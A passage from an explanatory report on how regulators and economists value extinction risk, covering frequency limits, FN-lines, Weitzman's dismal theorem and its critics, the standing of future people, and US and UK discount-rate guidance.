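A natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year would be about 900,000 times the extended British limit, but this rate is an upper bound, and the true one could be far lower. It would also be a lenient limit for a new technology, since it amounts to about 9,200 expected deaths a year. Our ancestors' survival is not evidence that such a technology is safe, because they never had it.

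For ordinary industrial accidents, a good safety record can be evidence that a frequency limit is being met. To be 95 percent confident that an accident happens less than once in a given number of years, an analyst needs a record about three times that long without one. HSE's limit of one in 5,000 years therefore requires 15,000 years of operation, which 1,000 similar plants would reach in 15 years. The extended British limit would require 2.4 trillion years without an extinction. There is only one humanity to observe, and the whole history of the genus *Homo* is too short by a factor of more than a million.

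Engineers estimate the frequency of rare accidents by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. If an accident requires four safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times, the chance that all four fail together is one in a trillion, provided the failures are independent. But if a single flaw has even a one in a billion chance of disabling all four, the true figure is about 1,000 times higher. Testing the safeguards one at a time might never reveal the flaw.

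Even for chemical plants, different models have given the same type of plant different levels of risk, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. The Netherlands responded by standardizing its methods, on the view that results should be comparable more than correct in absolute terms. This is a sensible way to treat hundreds of plants equally, but it does little to help assess a hazard with nothing similar to compare it with, because only the absolute number matters there.

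The chance that a safety analysis is wrong can also be enough to reach or exceed the limit. Suppose a study finds no way for a technology to cause extinction, but there is a one in a million chance that the study is wrong, and if it is wrong the yearly risk is one in a million. The combined risk is 10^-12 a year, which is four-fifths of the extended British limit and 1,000 times the bound of 10^-15 that the physicist Adrian Kent proposed for particle colliders. Very few safety studies of a new technology could credibly be called that reliable. A limit this low for AI would face the same difficulty.

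In practice, regulators ignore accidents below a certain frequency. According to a 2020 account by the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, the size of a Dutch attention area would depend on the farthest-reaching accident more likely than one in a billion a year, though officials were still discussing whether to use one in 100 million. This loses almost nothing for a chemical plant, but applying the one-in-a-billion limit to extinction would mean ignoring a risk that the net-benefit test would justify spending $80 million a year to remove. A frequency limit for extinction is therefore either too low for anyone to verify or high enough to leave out risks that are worth a lot of money to reduce.

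### Plants that fail when a coin toss passes

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that, even for ordinary accidents, these lines are inconsistent and can give unreasonable conclusions.

The extended British line can easily lead to an unreasonable conclusion. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant kills 100 people and happens 120 times per million years. The line's limit for an accident of that size is 100 times per million years, so the plant fails, with 0.012 expected deaths a year. A second plant could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, at frequencies that put its curve exactly on the line. It passes, even though its expected deaths are roughly six times as high, at about 0.07 a year, and its largest possible accident would kill ten times as many people.

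The inconsistency appears when it is uncertain which plant a company will build. In another invented example, a company will toss a coin to choose between plants A and B. The only possible accident at plant A would kill 10 people, and the only possible accident at plant B would kill 100.

| | Accidents with 10 or more deaths, per million years | Accidents with 100 or more deaths, per million years | Result |
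|---|---|---|---|
| British line | 1,000 | 100 | |
| Plant A | 1,600 | 0 | Fails |
| Plant B | 160 | 160 | Fails |
| Coin toss | 880 | 80 | Passes |

Before the toss, each kind of accident has half its usual frequency, because there is an even chance that the company will build the plant where it could happen. The average of the two curves lies below the line. A regulator who followed the line would therefore approve the coin toss and then reject whichever plant it selected. The same thing happens without a coin if the regulator doesn't yet know which of two processes a company will use and thinks them equally likely.

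This happens because whether a plant meets the limit depends only on its worst point, where F is highest relative to the line. Plant A's worst point is at 10 deaths and plant B's is at 100, so averaging the curves lowers both. A rule that adds up harm over all accidents avoids this problem, since the total for the coin toss always lies halfway between the totals for the two plants. Here all three have 0.016 expected deaths a year. Evans and Verlander recommend one such rule, minimizing expected disutility, which is the average harm from accidents. Expected fatalities are one measure of it, and deaths weighted with an aversion exponent are another.

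The best defense of the lines is that they are screening tools. HSE admits that the method has drawbacks but has found it helpful "in the absence of much else". Under its withdrawn guidance, inspectors used rough estimates of societal risk to decide how thorough a company's own assessment needed to be. If a plant failed the screen by mistake, it would get a closer look, which costs money but does little harm. Passing a plant by mistake is more worrying, although the company would still have to follow good practice and adopt reasonable safety measures.

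This is a fair defense when a few inspectors have to sort through hundreds of similar sites. It is much weaker for extinction, because few hazards could kill everyone and each is important enough for a full analysis from the start. A line would then be used for the final decision, and Evans and Verlander's objections are strongest against that use.

Their own rule is also hard to apply to extinction. It requires a number for how bad extinction would be, which surveys about rail accidents can't provide. It also requires a frequency. An analyst who thinks 10^-6, 10^-9 and 10^-12 a year are equally likely can average them, but nearly all of the average, about 3.3 × 10^-7, comes from the highest guess.

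## Fat-tailed uncertainty and Weitzman's dismal theorem

When an analyst averages several guesses about a tiny probability, the highest guess largely determines the result. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, found conditions under which this kind of averaging gives no finite result, because the expected benefit of preventing disasters grows without limit as the analyst includes more extreme ones. He called this the dismal theorem.

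Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, worked out the theorem with global warming in mind. He thought that about half a dozen other threats might need the same treatment, including asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems. If he was right, the net-benefit test may give no reliable answer for events that could kill everyone.

### Thin tails and fat tails

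The tails of a probability distribution are the parts far from the middle, where extreme outcomes lie. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail, it falls much more slowly. For example, each doubling of the outcome's size might divide the probability by only eight.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared thin and fat tails for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. He fitted a normal curve, which has a thin tail, and a Pareto curve, the standard example of a fat tail, to the same two judgments: a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C.

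| Warming of at least | Probability, fat tail | Probability, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

At 10°C the fat-tailed probability is 20,000 times the thin-tailed one. We can learn little from past data about which curve is right, because nearly all of it comes from conditions much closer to the present climate.

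### How limited data produce a fat tail

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting the damage from any catastrophe. He assumes that people have constant relative risk aversion, written here as h:

U(C) = C^(1−h) ÷ (1 − h)

With this utility function, halving a person's consumption multiplies the value of her next dollar by 2^h, however rich she was. If h is 2, the next dollar is worth four times as much, as in Hall and colleagues' calculation for covid-19.

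One more unit of future consumption adds C^(−h) to utility. To guarantee that extra unit, people today would give up

weight = β × E[C^(−h)]

where β is a discount for time and E is the average over all possible values of C, weighted by their probabilities. In a cost-benefit analysis, this is the weight on a future benefit that is certain to arrive.

Suppose the logarithm of C has a normal distribution, and the analyst knows its mean m and its standard deviation s. Then

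E[C^(−h)] = exp(−h × m + h² × s² ÷ 2)

This is always finite. If h is 2 and m is 0, so that the median forecast is for consumption to stay at today's level, the average is exp(2s²), which is 7.4 if s is 1 and about 3,000 if s is 2.

Nobody knows s, so the analyst must infer it from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman likens to the findings of n separate studies. He assumes that before seeing them, the analyst gives each value of s a weight proportional to 1/s^k. After the analyst sees them, the weight on very large values of s falls roughly as 1/s^(n+k). To allow for this uncertainty, the analyst averages normal curves with different values of s. The result is a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal curve in the middle but has fat tails.

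The next table shows why this makes the weight infinite. The table uses n + k = 10, so the chance of a large s falls as 1/s^10.

| s | Average of C^(−2) | Relative chance of s | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 66 million | 1 in 59,000 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 79 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 75 million |

The analyst finds the overall average by adding up the last column over every possible s. Larger values of s are less likely, but the harm they imply grows much faster than their probability falls, so the sum is infinite.

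More data only delay this. If n + k is 100, the product is negligible when s is 10, but when s is 20 it has more than 200 digits. Weitzman proved that the same happens with almost any distribution whose spread is unknown, including one that would rule out unlimited losses if the analyst knew its spread.

When s is 20, an outcome one standard deviation below the middle forecast leaves people with about one 500-millionth of today's consumption. Everyone would starve long before consumption fell that far. The infinity comes from outcomes in which people in the model survive on almost no consumption and have very low utility.

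### A floor under consumption

Weitzman removed the infinity by putting a floor D under consumption, below which people die. To choose the floor, he introduced what he called a "VSL-like parameter", written λ. It is the rate at which people trade consumption for a lower probability of the catastrophe, measured in multiples of present consumption. If h is 2, the floor is

D = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

For the death of one person, Weitzman put λ at about 100, because common estimates of the VSL are roughly 100 times annual consumption per person. The floor is then about 1 percent of today's consumption. He thought λ should be much higher for the end of civilization or of life on Earth. His example of 1,000 lowers the floor to 0.1 percent.

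The dismal theorem states that, for any amount of data, the weight on future consumption grows without limit as λ grows. If an analyst knew λ, collecting more data would eventually bring the weight to its true value. But the analyst has only the existing data and doesn't know λ, so a critic can always propose a higher λ and get a higher weight.

A simpler case shows how much depends on the floor. Suppose future consumption is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, h is 2, and anything below a floor c counts as if it were c. Outcomes below the floor have a probability of c and a value of 1/c² each, so they contribute 1/c. The rest contribute 1/c − 1. The average is therefore

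E[C^(−2)] = 2/c − 1

With the same probabilities, a floor of 0.1 gives 19, a floor of 0.01 gives 199 and a floor of 0.001 gives 1,999. About 95 percent of the 1,999 comes from outcomes in which people lose at least 99 percent of their consumption, although together these have a 1 percent chance.

Economists who estimate the cost of climate change by running a computer model thousands of times with random inputs can miss rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a simulation with 1,000 runs will probably miss it. Weitzman wanted modelers to sample the worst cases deliberately, including those that destroy 99 percent of consumption or more.

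Weitzman also suggested that economists' argument about discounting might matter less than the argument about catastrophes. He is right in the limit, because no positive β makes an infinite weight finite. But with a finite floor, discounting matters a great deal. Over 200 years, discounting utility at 1 percent a year lowers the weight of 1,999 to about 270, and discounting at 3 percent lowers it to less than 5.

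### An infinite price and a finite payment

People might put an infinite value on the first extra unit of future consumption without being willing to give up everything they have. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange argued in 2014 that readings of the dismal theorem confuse the infinite value with a willingness to give up everything. Weitzman had treated an infinite value as equivalent, for his purposes, to a willingness to spend all output on avoiding the disaster.

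The simple case above supports the distinction. Suppose there is no floor, so the first unit saved for the future is infinitely valuable, and people can store consumption today in a form that survives any disaster. If they store an amount t, the last unit reduces utility today by 1/(1 − t)² and adds 1/(t × (1 + t)) in the future, ignoring any discount for time. The two are equal when t is one-third, so people would save a third of what they have and stop, because with that much guaranteed, another unit is no longer worth more in the future than it is today.

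They might instead be able to pay for a policy that guarantees future consumption of 1. The next table shows the most they would pay for it.

| Floor | Weight on the first extra unit | Most people would pay to remove the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 70% of present consumption |
| 0.01 | 199 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 1,999 | 87% |

The weight rises a hundredfold while the payment rises by about a quarter. Horowitz and Lange's objection is therefore serious for anyone who wants to derive a budget from the infinite weight, but it doesn't refute the theorem. As the floor approaches zero, the payment slowly approaches 100 percent, so Weitzman's stronger claim also holds in this example if there is no floor.

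The objection also loses much of its force when a disaster is unlikely and kills everyone. Stored food is no use to a species that no longer exists, and the only thing worth buying is a lower probability of the disaster. In Weitzman's model with h equal to 2, the largest share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of such a disaster is

share = λq ÷ (1 + λq)

This is the same correction that Hall and colleagues applied to their linear formula. In Weitzman's example, if λ is 1,000 and the probability is 0.5 percent, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption. With λ at 100, the figure he thought reasonable for one person's life, they would give up 33 percent.

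### How fat a tail the theorem needs

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applied to many real problems. He concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), and again in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

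Nordhaus gives the most detailed version of his argument in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. He asks readers to imagine an official who decides how far from a fault line people may build. She first plans for the worst earthquake expected in a century and sets the distance at 100 meters. She then considers the worst in 1,000 years, and in 10,000. Usually the right distance soon stops changing much, so she can ignore even rarer earthquakes. The dismal theorem describes a case in which the distance keeps growing, from 200 meters to 400 to 1,000 and beyond.

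Whether the average is finite depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a small fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a. Then E[C^(−h)] is finite if a is greater than h, and infinite otherwise. In the simple case above, a is 1 and h is 2, so the average is infinite without a floor on consumption. A fat tail therefore produces an infinite average only if it is fat enough relative to people's aversion to losses.

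Nordhaus estimated *a* from the economic history of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. His estimate of *a* was 4.2 for all declines of at least 15 percent, and 2.4, plus or minus 0.75, for declines of more than 70 percent.

Nordhaus took 3 as a typical value of a and argued that the theorem would require an h of at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal risk aversion. His threshold appears to be too high by one, because his estimates describe the chance of falling below a given level. The theorem then requires only that h be at least a, so an h of 3 would be enough. With his estimate for the worst declines, h would need to be only 2.4, which is close to the value of 2 that Weitzman and many others use.

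The worst declines are also weak evidence. Nordhaus notes that his ten-year periods overlap, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are, and that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Liberia could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them. A catastrophe that struck every country at once would leave no outside country to trade with or send aid. Also, no country's history includes the death of its whole population.

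He had a better argument about absurd spending. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth. With constant relative risk aversion, an h above 1 and no floor, people would pay this even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20, or far smaller. No government behaves like this, and it is hard to believe that one should. Any finite λ avoids the problem. If λ is 1,000 and the chance is one in ten billion, people would give up a ten-millionth of their consumption, or about $10 million if the world consumes $100 trillion a year.

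Nordhaus also observed that Weitzman's theorem leaves out policy. If an asteroid is too large for anyone to deflect, its size makes no difference to what a government should do. Infinite losses are hard to compare too, because a program that halves the chance of an infinite loss still leaves an infinite expected loss. Taken literally, the calculation can't show that the program achieved anything. The remedies may also have fat tails. For example, Weitzman mentions that carbon dioxide buried underground might escape.

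Nordhaus tried to use physical evidence to rule out the extreme tail for climate change. He argued from a 400,000-year record in Antarctic ice that doubling carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would cut off the distribution of temperatures. Weitzman replied that limiting the warming would not limit the harm. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated that after 11 or 12°C of warming, the places where more than half of people now live would, at least once a year, be hot enough to kill a person after about six hours outdoors.

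Nordhaus's model, however, put the damage from 10°C of warming at only 19 percent of output, which is equivalent to the economy growing at 1.9 percent a year for two centuries instead of 2 percent. With damage that mild, even a fat tail of temperatures has little effect on policy. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus did not intend the damage formula for such high temperatures, but economists had no better one.

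### Putting a bound on utility

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Robert Pindyck (2011) attributed the problem to the utility function. He argued that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as people get poorer. If that value has an upper bound, its expectation is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one.

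An invented example shows how. A thin-tailed world has a 20 percent chance that consumption falls to 0.3. A fat-tailed world has a 1 percent chance that it falls to 0.1 or below, a 0.1 percent chance that it falls to 0.01 or below, and so on. Otherwise, consumption stays at 1 in both worlds.

| Floor | Average of C^(−2), thin tail | Average of C^(−2), fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 11.9 |

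With the higher floor, the case for protecting the future is stronger in the thin-tailed world, because moderately bad outcomes are much more common there. Pindyck is right that economists shouldn't neglect ordinary bad outcomes while they argue about the tail. But lowering the floor to 0.01 reverses the comparison, so the result still depends on the choice of floor.

Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch considered bounded utility in 2014. A good general argument for it is that if utility has no lower bound, an outcome of any probability, however small, can be bad enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. A person who reasoned this way would spend her life guarding against the worst remote possibility.

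One way to bound utility is to replace −1/C with −1/(C + b), where b is a small positive number. The worst possible outcome then has a utility of −1/b instead of minus infinity. In the simple case where consumption is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of an extra unit becomes 1/b − 1/(1 + b). That is about 9 if b is 0.1, 99 if b is 0.01 and 999 if b is 0.001. The average is now finite, but it depends on b almost exactly as it depended on the floor before.

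Choosing b means deciding how much worse it is to lose all of one's consumption than to lose half of it. With b at 0.1, losing everything is about 12 times as bad as losing half, and with b at 0.001 it is about 1,000 times as bad. Economists can study how people feel about losing half of what they have, but they have no comparable evidence about losing everything.

Another problem is that Weitzman's welfare function describes a typical person's consumption and leaves the number of people fixed. In a real catastrophe many people would die, and the survivors might each have about as much as before. If welfare is the average utility of the living, a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the survivors' consumption unchanged would count as no loss, which can't be right. If welfare is a sum over everyone, and each death subtracts a finite amount, then even the death of everyone alive is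 a finite loss, though a very large one. Weitzman's model produces an infinite expected loss only because it represents mass death as extreme poverty.

### Weitzman's defense

Weitzman called the infinity a "side show" that had distracted people from the real issue, which was that the answer is not robust. An economist can make it finite by capping the losses, bounding utility or cutting off the tail, but the result is still large, and its size depends on a technical choice that hardly anyone can defend in detail.

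Weitzman made the same point in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he observed that Nordhaus used a utility function with constant relative risk aversion in all of his own modeling. If that function gives absurd results in extreme conditions, Nordhaus's results may also depend on it in ways nobody has checked. This is a fair reply to Nordhaus, but it does less to support the dismal theorem, because a flaw in Nordhaus's model isn't evidence for Weitzman's.

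Some critics expect people to learn how serious a threat is and then change course, but Weitzman doubted that this would work for the climate. If the world stopped all emissions after carbon dioxide had peaked, roughly 70 percent of the excess would still be in the air a century later and 40 percent after 1,000 years. He accepted that waiting is sensible for pollution that clears quickly. Waiting is a poor strategy against an extinction that comes without warning, because nobody would be left to change course.

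His argument about disagreement is more open to question. Weitzman argued that a policymaker who thinks a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed model are equally likely to be right should lean toward the fat-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse than wrongly relying on it. He compared the policymaker to a homeowner with two advisers, one who says fire insurance is unnecessary and one who says it is essential.

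The comparison works for houses because insurers have records of many fires, so the homeowner can find out which adviser is closer to the truth. No such records exist for extinction, and if the policymaker simply averages the two advisers' probabilities, the higher one again largely determines the result. The policy would then depend on how much weight the most alarming estimate deserves, which Weitzman's theorem does not help determine.

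Weitzman concluded that economists should still carry out cost-benefit analyses of climate change, but with many different assumptions about the extremes, and that they should tell politicians plainly how much the results depend on those assumptions. Skott (2026), in *Climate change and economic analysis*, also finds that the implications of climate models depend critically on very uncertain factors. He suggests that economists spend less effort on calculating ideal policies and more on how to get countries to cooperate and share the costs.

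### What is left of the theorem for extinction

Extinction is in one respect simpler than the cases Weitzman had in mind, because the loss of present lives can't get any larger once everyone is dead. If extinction counts as a finite loss, the expected loss is finite too, and the dismal theorem does not strictly hold. The shape of the tail beyond the point of extinction also makes no difference, so an analyst needs only the total probability that the event is bad enough to kill everyone and a value for λ.

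Both numbers are very uncertain, however, and the result is no more reliable than their product. The next table shows the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a risk of extinction, according to Weitzman's formula with h equal to 2.

| Value of λ | Probability 1 in a million | Probability 1 in 10,000 | Probability 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
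| 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

Even the smallest figure in the table is large, about $10 billion if the world consumes $100 trillion a year. The largest would leave people with almost nothing to live on, and Hammitt's doubts about whether anyone would pay such large shares apply here too.

Fat tails matter in this calculation because they can greatly increase the probability of extreme warming. Weitzman's fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves for climate sensitivity both fit the same two judgments about moderate warming. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that 10°C of warming would mean the death of humanity. With λ at 1,000, the fat-tailed curve then implies giving up 93 percent of consumption to avoid that warming, while the thin-tailed curve implies giving up 0.07 percent.

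For some hazards the probability is much less uncertain. Astronomers know the orbits of asteroids fairly well, and how often large ones have struck the Earth. Weitzman considered a collision of a size that happens once in 100 million years, which has about a 1 in 500,000 chance in the next two centuries. With λ at 1,000, removing that risk would be worth 0.2 percent of consumption. Analysts might disagree about λ, but new evidence is unlikely to multiply the probability by 1,000.

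He contrasted this with his own estimate of a 1 percent chance that warming eventually exceeds 20°C, which he thought would destroy the planet as we know it. He reached the estimate by averaging the results of 22 published studies and adding a rough allowance for methane escaping from thawing ground. Nordhaus objected to the averaging, since it can give a vague study as much influence as a precise one. Weitzman agreed that the figure was extremely crude and said it was not based on hard science. He gave no estimate for runaway computer systems.

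Better science might eventually narrow the range of probabilities, but it can't determine λ. Weitzman's figure of 100 comes from studies of what people pay for their own safety, but he had no study to support raising it to 1,000 for civilization, only the belief that the end of civilization would be worse than the deaths of the people living in it.

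## Whether future people and losses other than death are counted

An event that killed everyone alive would also prevent every later birth. Whether this affects the net-benefit test depends on standing, the economists' term for whose gains and losses an analyst counts. Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae described this problem in *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986). In practice, it comes up most often over foreigners. In its 2003 Circular A-4, OMB told American agencies to focus on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. In its 2023 revision, OMB also explained when agencies could consider the global effects of their rules, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million prevents 340 expected deaths in the United States and 8,000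 worldwide, so including foreigners multiplies the count by about 24.

### People who would never be born

People living in 2150 cannot pay for policies today, but many of them will be born whatever a government decides about sea walls, for example. An analyst can estimate how a flood would harm them and price that harm on their behalf. This doesn't work for people whose existence depends on the decision. Willingness to pay compares a person's life with a measure to her life without it, and someone who would never be born without the measure has only the first of these. She has no income to give up, and there is nobody to compensate if the measure fails.

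Agencies already leave people who are never born out of their analysis of ordinary rules. In *Car Seats as Contraception* (2020), Jordan Nickerson and David Solomon studied American laws that require children to use car seats until they are older. Many cars can't fit three car seats in the back, so some parents don't have a third child. Nickerson and Solomon estimated that the laws saved 57 children in 2017 and led to about 8,000 fewer births. The net-benefit test includes the 57 children saved but not the 8,000 births prevented. Counting those births as lost lives would imply that car seats are among the deadliest products in America, which hardly anyone believes.

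Leaving out future people is harder to accept when nobody at all would be born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

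With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. A count of present deaths therefore makes extinction about 1 percent worse. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants, and Parfit pointed out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If those descendants averaged ten million births a year for just one million years, ten trillion more people would live, or 1,250 times as many as are alive now. (The physicist Adrian Kent and the policy researcher Jason Matheny have used counts like this to price particular risks.)

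### A great loss, a small loss or no loss

Parfit named two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, and extinction removes nearly all the happiness there could be. Others care more about science, art and moral progress, most of which may still lie ahead. Both groups must assume the future would be good on balance. The utilitarians must also accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant.

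On another view, the absence of future people is no loss, because it happens to nobody. Jan Narveson wrote in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Someone who agrees can still think extinction would be terrible, because it would kill eight billion people who want to live. It is harder for them to explain why it would be wrong to have a child who is certain to suffer severely. If that child's suffering counts against having her, it is not obvious why another child's happiness shouldn't count in favor of having him.

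On an intermediate view, humanity's survival matters, but its value doesn't grow in proportion to the number of future people. A world with a thousand more generations might be somewhat better than one with ten more, but not a hundred times better. Someone with this view would count extinction as a loss beyond the present deaths, perhaps one of comparable size, but would not base every budget decision on ten trillion possible people. This is probably closest to how most people feel, though any particular size for the extra loss is hard to defend.

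The net-benefit test, as agencies use it, gives the same number as Narveson's view because analysts add up only the payments of people who exist. His argument was not the reason agencies adopted the test.

### How people compare extinction with near-extinction

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that extinction should be prevented. In the main British study, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Of those who ranked them in that order from best to worst, only 23 percent thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second.

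Other participants answered different versions of the question. 44 percent found extinction uniquely bad in this sense when the question was about zebras instead of humans, and 47 percent did when a virus sterilized people instead of killing them. The share also rose when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences, and it reached 77 percent when they described the future that extinction would prevent as much better than the present.

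Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, which seems right given the sterilization result. The 77 percent figure is weaker support for Parfit, because the researchers told participants that the future would be wonderful, which nobody can guarantee. Participants also didn't have to work within a budget, so someone who thinks the last 20 percent of deaths matter most might still pay very little to prevent them.

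### Paying for descendants

Future people could still affect the price indirectly, because present people care about them. A grandmother might pay $10 to lower her own risk of dying in an extinction by one in a million, and another $10 to make her family line more likely to continue. The second $10 is part of her willingness to pay, whether or not future people themselves count morally.

Economists are wary of adding what people would pay for others' safety, because doing so can count the same benefit twice. Suppose two sisters could each buy a safety device for $120. Each values her own safety at $100 and would pay $50 for her sister's. The benefits total $300 and the costs $240, so the purchase passes a cost-benefit test. But each sister has paid $120 for something worth $100 to her, and if they care about each other's overall well-being, each is also worse off because the other lost $20.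 The total is misleading because it includes each sister's concern for the other's safety but not her concern for the other's expense.

In *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (1991), Michael Jones-Lee examined whether the VSL should include people's concern for others. It should leave this concern out if people care about others' well-being in general, but include all of it if they care only about others' safety and not their money. Real concern is probably a mixture of the two, which surveys have trouble separating.

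Double counting is a less serious worry for descendants who would otherwise never exist. The calculation includes no payments from them, so their grandparents' payments don't duplicate any, and they bear none of the cost unless the government borrows. An analyst would still double count by adding a separate sum for the descendants' own happiness to what their grandparents would pay for it.

Income limits how much weight willingness to pay can give future people. If every American matched the grandmother's second $10, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk would be worth $6.8 billion instead of $3.4 billion. Giving each of Parfit's future people the same weight as a living person would raise the price more than a thousandfold, to over $12,000 per American, which very few would pay. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's calculation for AI risk treats future generations differently from Charles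 Jones's, but both support substantial spending even without counting those generations.

### What discounting leaves of the future

Even analysts who give future people full standing usually discount what happens to them. At an annual rate r, a benefit t years away keeps 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t of its value. A benefit 100 years away therefore keeps about 5 percent of its value at a rate of 3 percent, and about 0.1 percent at 7 percent. If extinction killed eight billion people 500 years from now, it would count as about 3,000 deaths today at 3 percent, and as far less than one at 7 percent.

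These figures assume a constant VSL, but the VSL rises with income. If it grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, preventing a death in 100 years is worth about 38 percent as much as preventing one today. An analyst who discounts without raising the VSL gives future lives much less value than the theory justifies.

The 2003 Circular A-4 recommended that American agencies use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, and let them add a test at a lower positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. In November 2023, OMB replaced it with a version that used 2 percent (OMB 2023). OMB's appendix (2023) derives that rate from the average yield on government bonds over 30 years, which was 1.7 percent after inflation, plus 0.3 points to adjust for a different measure of inflation. The National Law Review reported that the rate would have fallen gradually to 1.1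 percent for effects in 2164 to 2172. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, with its rates of 3 and 7 percent.

Bond yields are a reasonable guide to how people trade their own money over ten years. They are poor evidence of how much one generation owes another, which is partly why Britain builds its rate from separate parts. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance from February of that year, uses the formula

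rate = pure time preference + catastrophic risk + (elasticity × growth)

0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

The last part of the discount rate reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. HM Treasury leaves it out for effects on life and health, because a year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. Both the full rate and this lower one fall for effects more than 30 years away.

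In the autumn of 2026 the government cut the headline discount rate to 3 percent (University of York, 2026). The cut followed an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of its 23 recommendations in full and five in part. One recommendation was a lower rate for projects that protect society against disasters, such as pandemic preparedness.

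| Rule | Discount rate | Value kept after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular | 7% | 0.1% |
| US, 2003 circular | 3% | 5% |
| US, 2023 revision (rescinded) | 2%, then falling | At least 14% |
| UK, February 2026, most effects | 3.5% falling to 2.5% | 5% |
| UK, February 2026, life and health | 1.5% falling to 1.07% | 28% |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal, most projects | 3% falling to 2.25% | 8% |
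| Freeman and Groom's proposal, disaster protection | 1.5% falling to 0.75% | 34% |

The reason for the lowest rate is that survivors of a disaster would be poor, so help would be worth more to them. This reasoning makes sense for a pandemic but not for extinction, which would leave no survivors.

Pure time preference is the only part of the British formula that counts people for less simply because they live later. At half a percent a year, it gives a person 1,000 years away less than 1 percent of the weight of a person today. For projects that last more than 50 years, HM Treasury asked officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. Freeman and Groom would drop that test and show the undiscounted benefits for each period instead. For effects more than 125 years away, they would stop using standard discount rates and analyze people's welfare directly, because small errors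 in the rate compound into enormous ones.

The discount rate's 1 percent allowance for catastrophic risk can hide the benefit of preventing extinction. Freeman and Groom note that the allowance includes existential risk, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified amounts. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving another century. Discounting a new railway for the chance that nobody will be around to use it is reasonable, but a measure against extinction changes that chance. If it permanently lowered the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, humanity's expected future would grow from 100 years to 111, and an analyst who kept the allowance at 1 percent would miss the gain. The review recommends keeping the 1 percent but treating it as an adjustment for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

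Any constant positive discount rate also caps the value of a steady future, however long it lasts. If the population stays at eight billion forever, a 3 percent rate makes all future years of life together worth about 33 years for each person alive today. Even at Britain's lower rates for life and health, with the last one extended forever, the total is about 79 years each, so Parfit's million years add little more than one long lifetime per person.

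### Losing control without losing lives

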